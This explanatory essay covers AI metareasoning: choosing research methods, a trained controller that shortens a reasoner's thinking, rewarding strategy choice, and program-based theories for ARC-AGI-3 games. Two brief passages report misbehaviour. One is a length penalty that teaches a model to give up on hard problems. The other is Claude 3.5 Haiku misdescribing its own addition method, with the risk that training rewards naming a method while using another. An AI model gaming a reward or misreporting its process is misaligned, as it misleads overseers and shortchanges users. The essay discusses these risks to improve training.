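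*Sage-Taiyi* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a system that proposes scientific ideas by choosing from a list of ten research methods, such as borrowing a mechanism from another field or working backwards from the desired result. The list includes the conditions under which each method applies, how the method divides the problem and how to evaluate the resulting ideas. To choose a method, the system's controller compares these conditions with a record of what the search has established so far. The controller also notes when several ideas depend on the same untested premise, because their agreement is then weak evidence.

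The system scored 54.0 on Taiyi-Bench, apparently the team's own benchmark, and the best rival scored 47.9. Working with experts, it also helped raise the yield of one chemical reaction from a trace to 84%. These results are encouraging for the system as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of how it picks methods, because the rival differs in many other ways and the experts contributed to the chemistry.

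### Deciding how long to think

Lieder and Griffiths's formula subtracts the cost of thinking from the value of the result. De Sabbata and colleagues applied the same trade-off to language models in *Rational metareasoning for large language models* (2024). In its simplest form, training of this kind uses the reward

reward = accuracy − price × length

A fixed penalty per token can teach a model to give up on hard problems. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and every thousand tokens subtracts 0.1. A right answer after 12,000 tokens then earns −0.2, which is less than a wrong answer earns after a few words. A smaller penalty avoids this but gives the model little incentive to be brief on easy problems.

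Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, used a reward that avoids this problem. They trained a small controller with 4 billion parameters to supervise a separate reasoning model, which they left unchanged. At paragraph breaks, the controller reads everything the reasoner has written and picks one of four actions:

- Continue: leave the reasoning alone.
- Fast think: ask for more concise reasoning.
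- Skip think: ask for only the steps that the solution needs.
- Stop think: ask for a conclusion and an answer.

For each training problem, the system produces several solutions and reinforces the controller's actions in those that earn more than the group's average. A wrong answer earns −1 whatever its length. A right answer earns

1 + 0.5 × (longest − length) / (longest − shortest)

where "longest" and "shortest" refer to the right answers in the group. If three right answers take 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, they earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. A long right answer therefore always beats a short wrong one.

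Wen and colleagues trained the controller with one reasoner and then tried it with others. Each row averages four mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Reasoner | Accuracy without → with controller | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (used in training) | 53.3% → 59.0% | −47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% → 62.1% | −45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% → 70.5% | −50.0% |
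| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% → 74.1% | −53.7% |

The controller shortened reasoning by about half with little loss of accuracy, even for models it had never supervised. This is evidence that it works on new models, but whether it would work on new kinds of problems is less certain, because the benchmarks are standard exams with answers a program can check. A rival method, ASAG, reached almost the same accuracy with the two Qwen3 models but shortened their reasoning by only 31% and 27%.

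The lengths in the table and the reward both exclude the text that the controller reads and writes. Wen and colleagues report that the whole system still answers considerably faster than the reasoner alone when both have the same amount of graphics memory.

Large general-purpose models were worse at controlling the reasoner than the small trained controller. With GPT-5.6 Luna in control, the 7-billion-parameter reasoner's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. With the trained controller, it rose to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. Luna and several other large models often cut the reasoning short on difficult problems. The small controller did too before training, when it chose "fast think" 87% of the time on the hardest problems in another mathematics set. After training, it chose "continue" 77% of the time on those problems. It therefore seems that even a strong model may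 need practice before it can judge how much thinking another model requires.

The result also depends on the size of the bonus for short answers. When Wen and colleagues doubled it, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped to 30.7%, well below the level without a controller.

Choosing how much to think is different from choosing which method to use. None of the four actions involves trying another method, asking for a missing fact or checking whether a familiar puzzle has changed. A model that had mistaken the golden sheep puzzle for the Monty Hall problem would still answer "switch", only sooner. The two choices overlap only when the alternative to analysis is a quick judgement, as with the question about an apple and an orange, where the best strategy is to stop early.

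### Rewarding the choice of strategy

Johnson and colleagues propose training strategy selection directly, by rewarding a model only when both its strategy and its output are right. Training on outputs alone would have rewarded Perplexity's Sonar for correctly telling the user to drive to the car wash, even though its reason was that walking burns calories. The stricter reward would not, so the model would not learn to repeat a strategy that gave the right answer by luck.

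The stricter reward would matter most where a wrong strategy often produces right answers, such as on multiple-choice questions, where guesses can succeed, or in training sets where a familiar method solves almost every problem.

However, someone has to label the right strategy for each problem. Liang and colleagues found that the most useful strategy depends on the model as well as the problem, so a label based on an expert's solution could penalise a model for choosing a different method it can finish. Experts may not agree on a label for an ill-structured problem.

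It is also difficult to tell which strategy a model used, because its own description can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added in another way. Rewarding a model for what it writes about its method could train it to name the right method while using a different one. It would be safer to base the reward on the model's behaviour. For example, a problem could be changed so that an unsuitable method gives a distinctive wrong answer, and that answer would suggest the model had used the method.

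Existing training methods do not fully implement the proposal. Wen and colleagues train a controller to make choices, but they reward it based only on whether the answer is right and how long it is. In *SteadyThought*, Peng and colleagues trained models to finish a line of reasoning when finishing it led to the right answer. That is closer to training a choice of strategy, but the training signal still depends on the outcome, so a lucky answer would count as a success.

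Developers could use minimal pairs like those in CORE-100 to reward a model for choosing the right strategy without having to label strategies. They could give credit only when the model gets both versions of a question right, so a model that always told people to drive would get none. To find out whether the model had learned to judge fit in general, they could train it on some kinds of condition, such as objects that must be present, and test it on another, such as opening hours.

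### Testing a theory by running it

A theory written in words can be so vague that almost no evidence would contradict it. *OPINE-World* describes a system for the ARC-AGI-3 games that writes its theory as a program, which makes definite predictions. The system keeps plain-language notes on ideas that are still too uncertain to program, such as a suspicion that an object's colour affects what it does.

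The system turns each screen into a list of objects and records what every action does to them. Its program must then reproduce the whole record. For every past step *t*,

*T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *s*ₜ₊₁ and *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) = *r*ₜ

Here *s* is the state of the game, *a* is the action, and *r* is the reward, such as winning a level. *T* and *R* are the parts of the program that predict the next state and the reward. A single mismatch is a counterexample, after which the system abandons its current plan, collects a few related observations, and rewrites the program until it accounts for all of them.

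When the program passes this check, the system uses it to search for a sequence of actions that should win the level. If the plan fails, the failure reveals an error that matters for winning. The program includes the goal, so reaching that goal without winning refutes the theory, as when the agent filled the three cups.

A program can still be wrong about things that have not happened yet, just as the first level of ka59 did not expose Opus 4.7's mistake about the teleporting click. The system therefore also looks for places where its understanding is weak. It keeps a tally of what each action has done to each type of object. If an action has *m* possible effects and the system has tried it *n* times, it estimates the probability of an effect as

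(1 + number of times it occurred) / (*m* + *n*)

It then calculates how uncertain the outcome is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies this by *n* to decide which puzzles to examine first. Suppose ten clicks on red blocks changed the colour five times and did nothing five times. The uncertainty is 1 and the priority is 10. If the split were nine to one, the uncertainty would be 0.65 and the priority 6.5. The games are deterministic, so a mixed record means the system has missed something, perhaps that a red block changes only when it touches a blue one. The system looks for a feature that separates the two outcomes and plans experiments where the outcome is still uncertain.

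With Claude Opus 4.8, the system completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4%, while the model alone scored 1.5%. Removing the tallies lowered the score by 20 points, to about 58%, so the rest of the system accounts for most of the gain.

The system and the model alone were not compared at equal compute, because the system uses several agents to explore, plan and rewrite code. The result is also weak evidence about unfamiliar problems because, although the games were new to the system, its designers built it for this benchmark and could study the public games. They supplied the general strategy, which was to find objects, model their behaviour and test those models, and Opus 4.8 applied it. GPT-6 Astra later wrote similar programs by itself when its harness allowed it to, so newer models may need less of this help.

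The method would be harder to use where the same action can have different results, as with a medical treatment, because mixed results may be due to chance instead of a missing cause. A program would have to predict probabilities there, and the system would need a rule for how far results could differ from predictions before it changed its theory.
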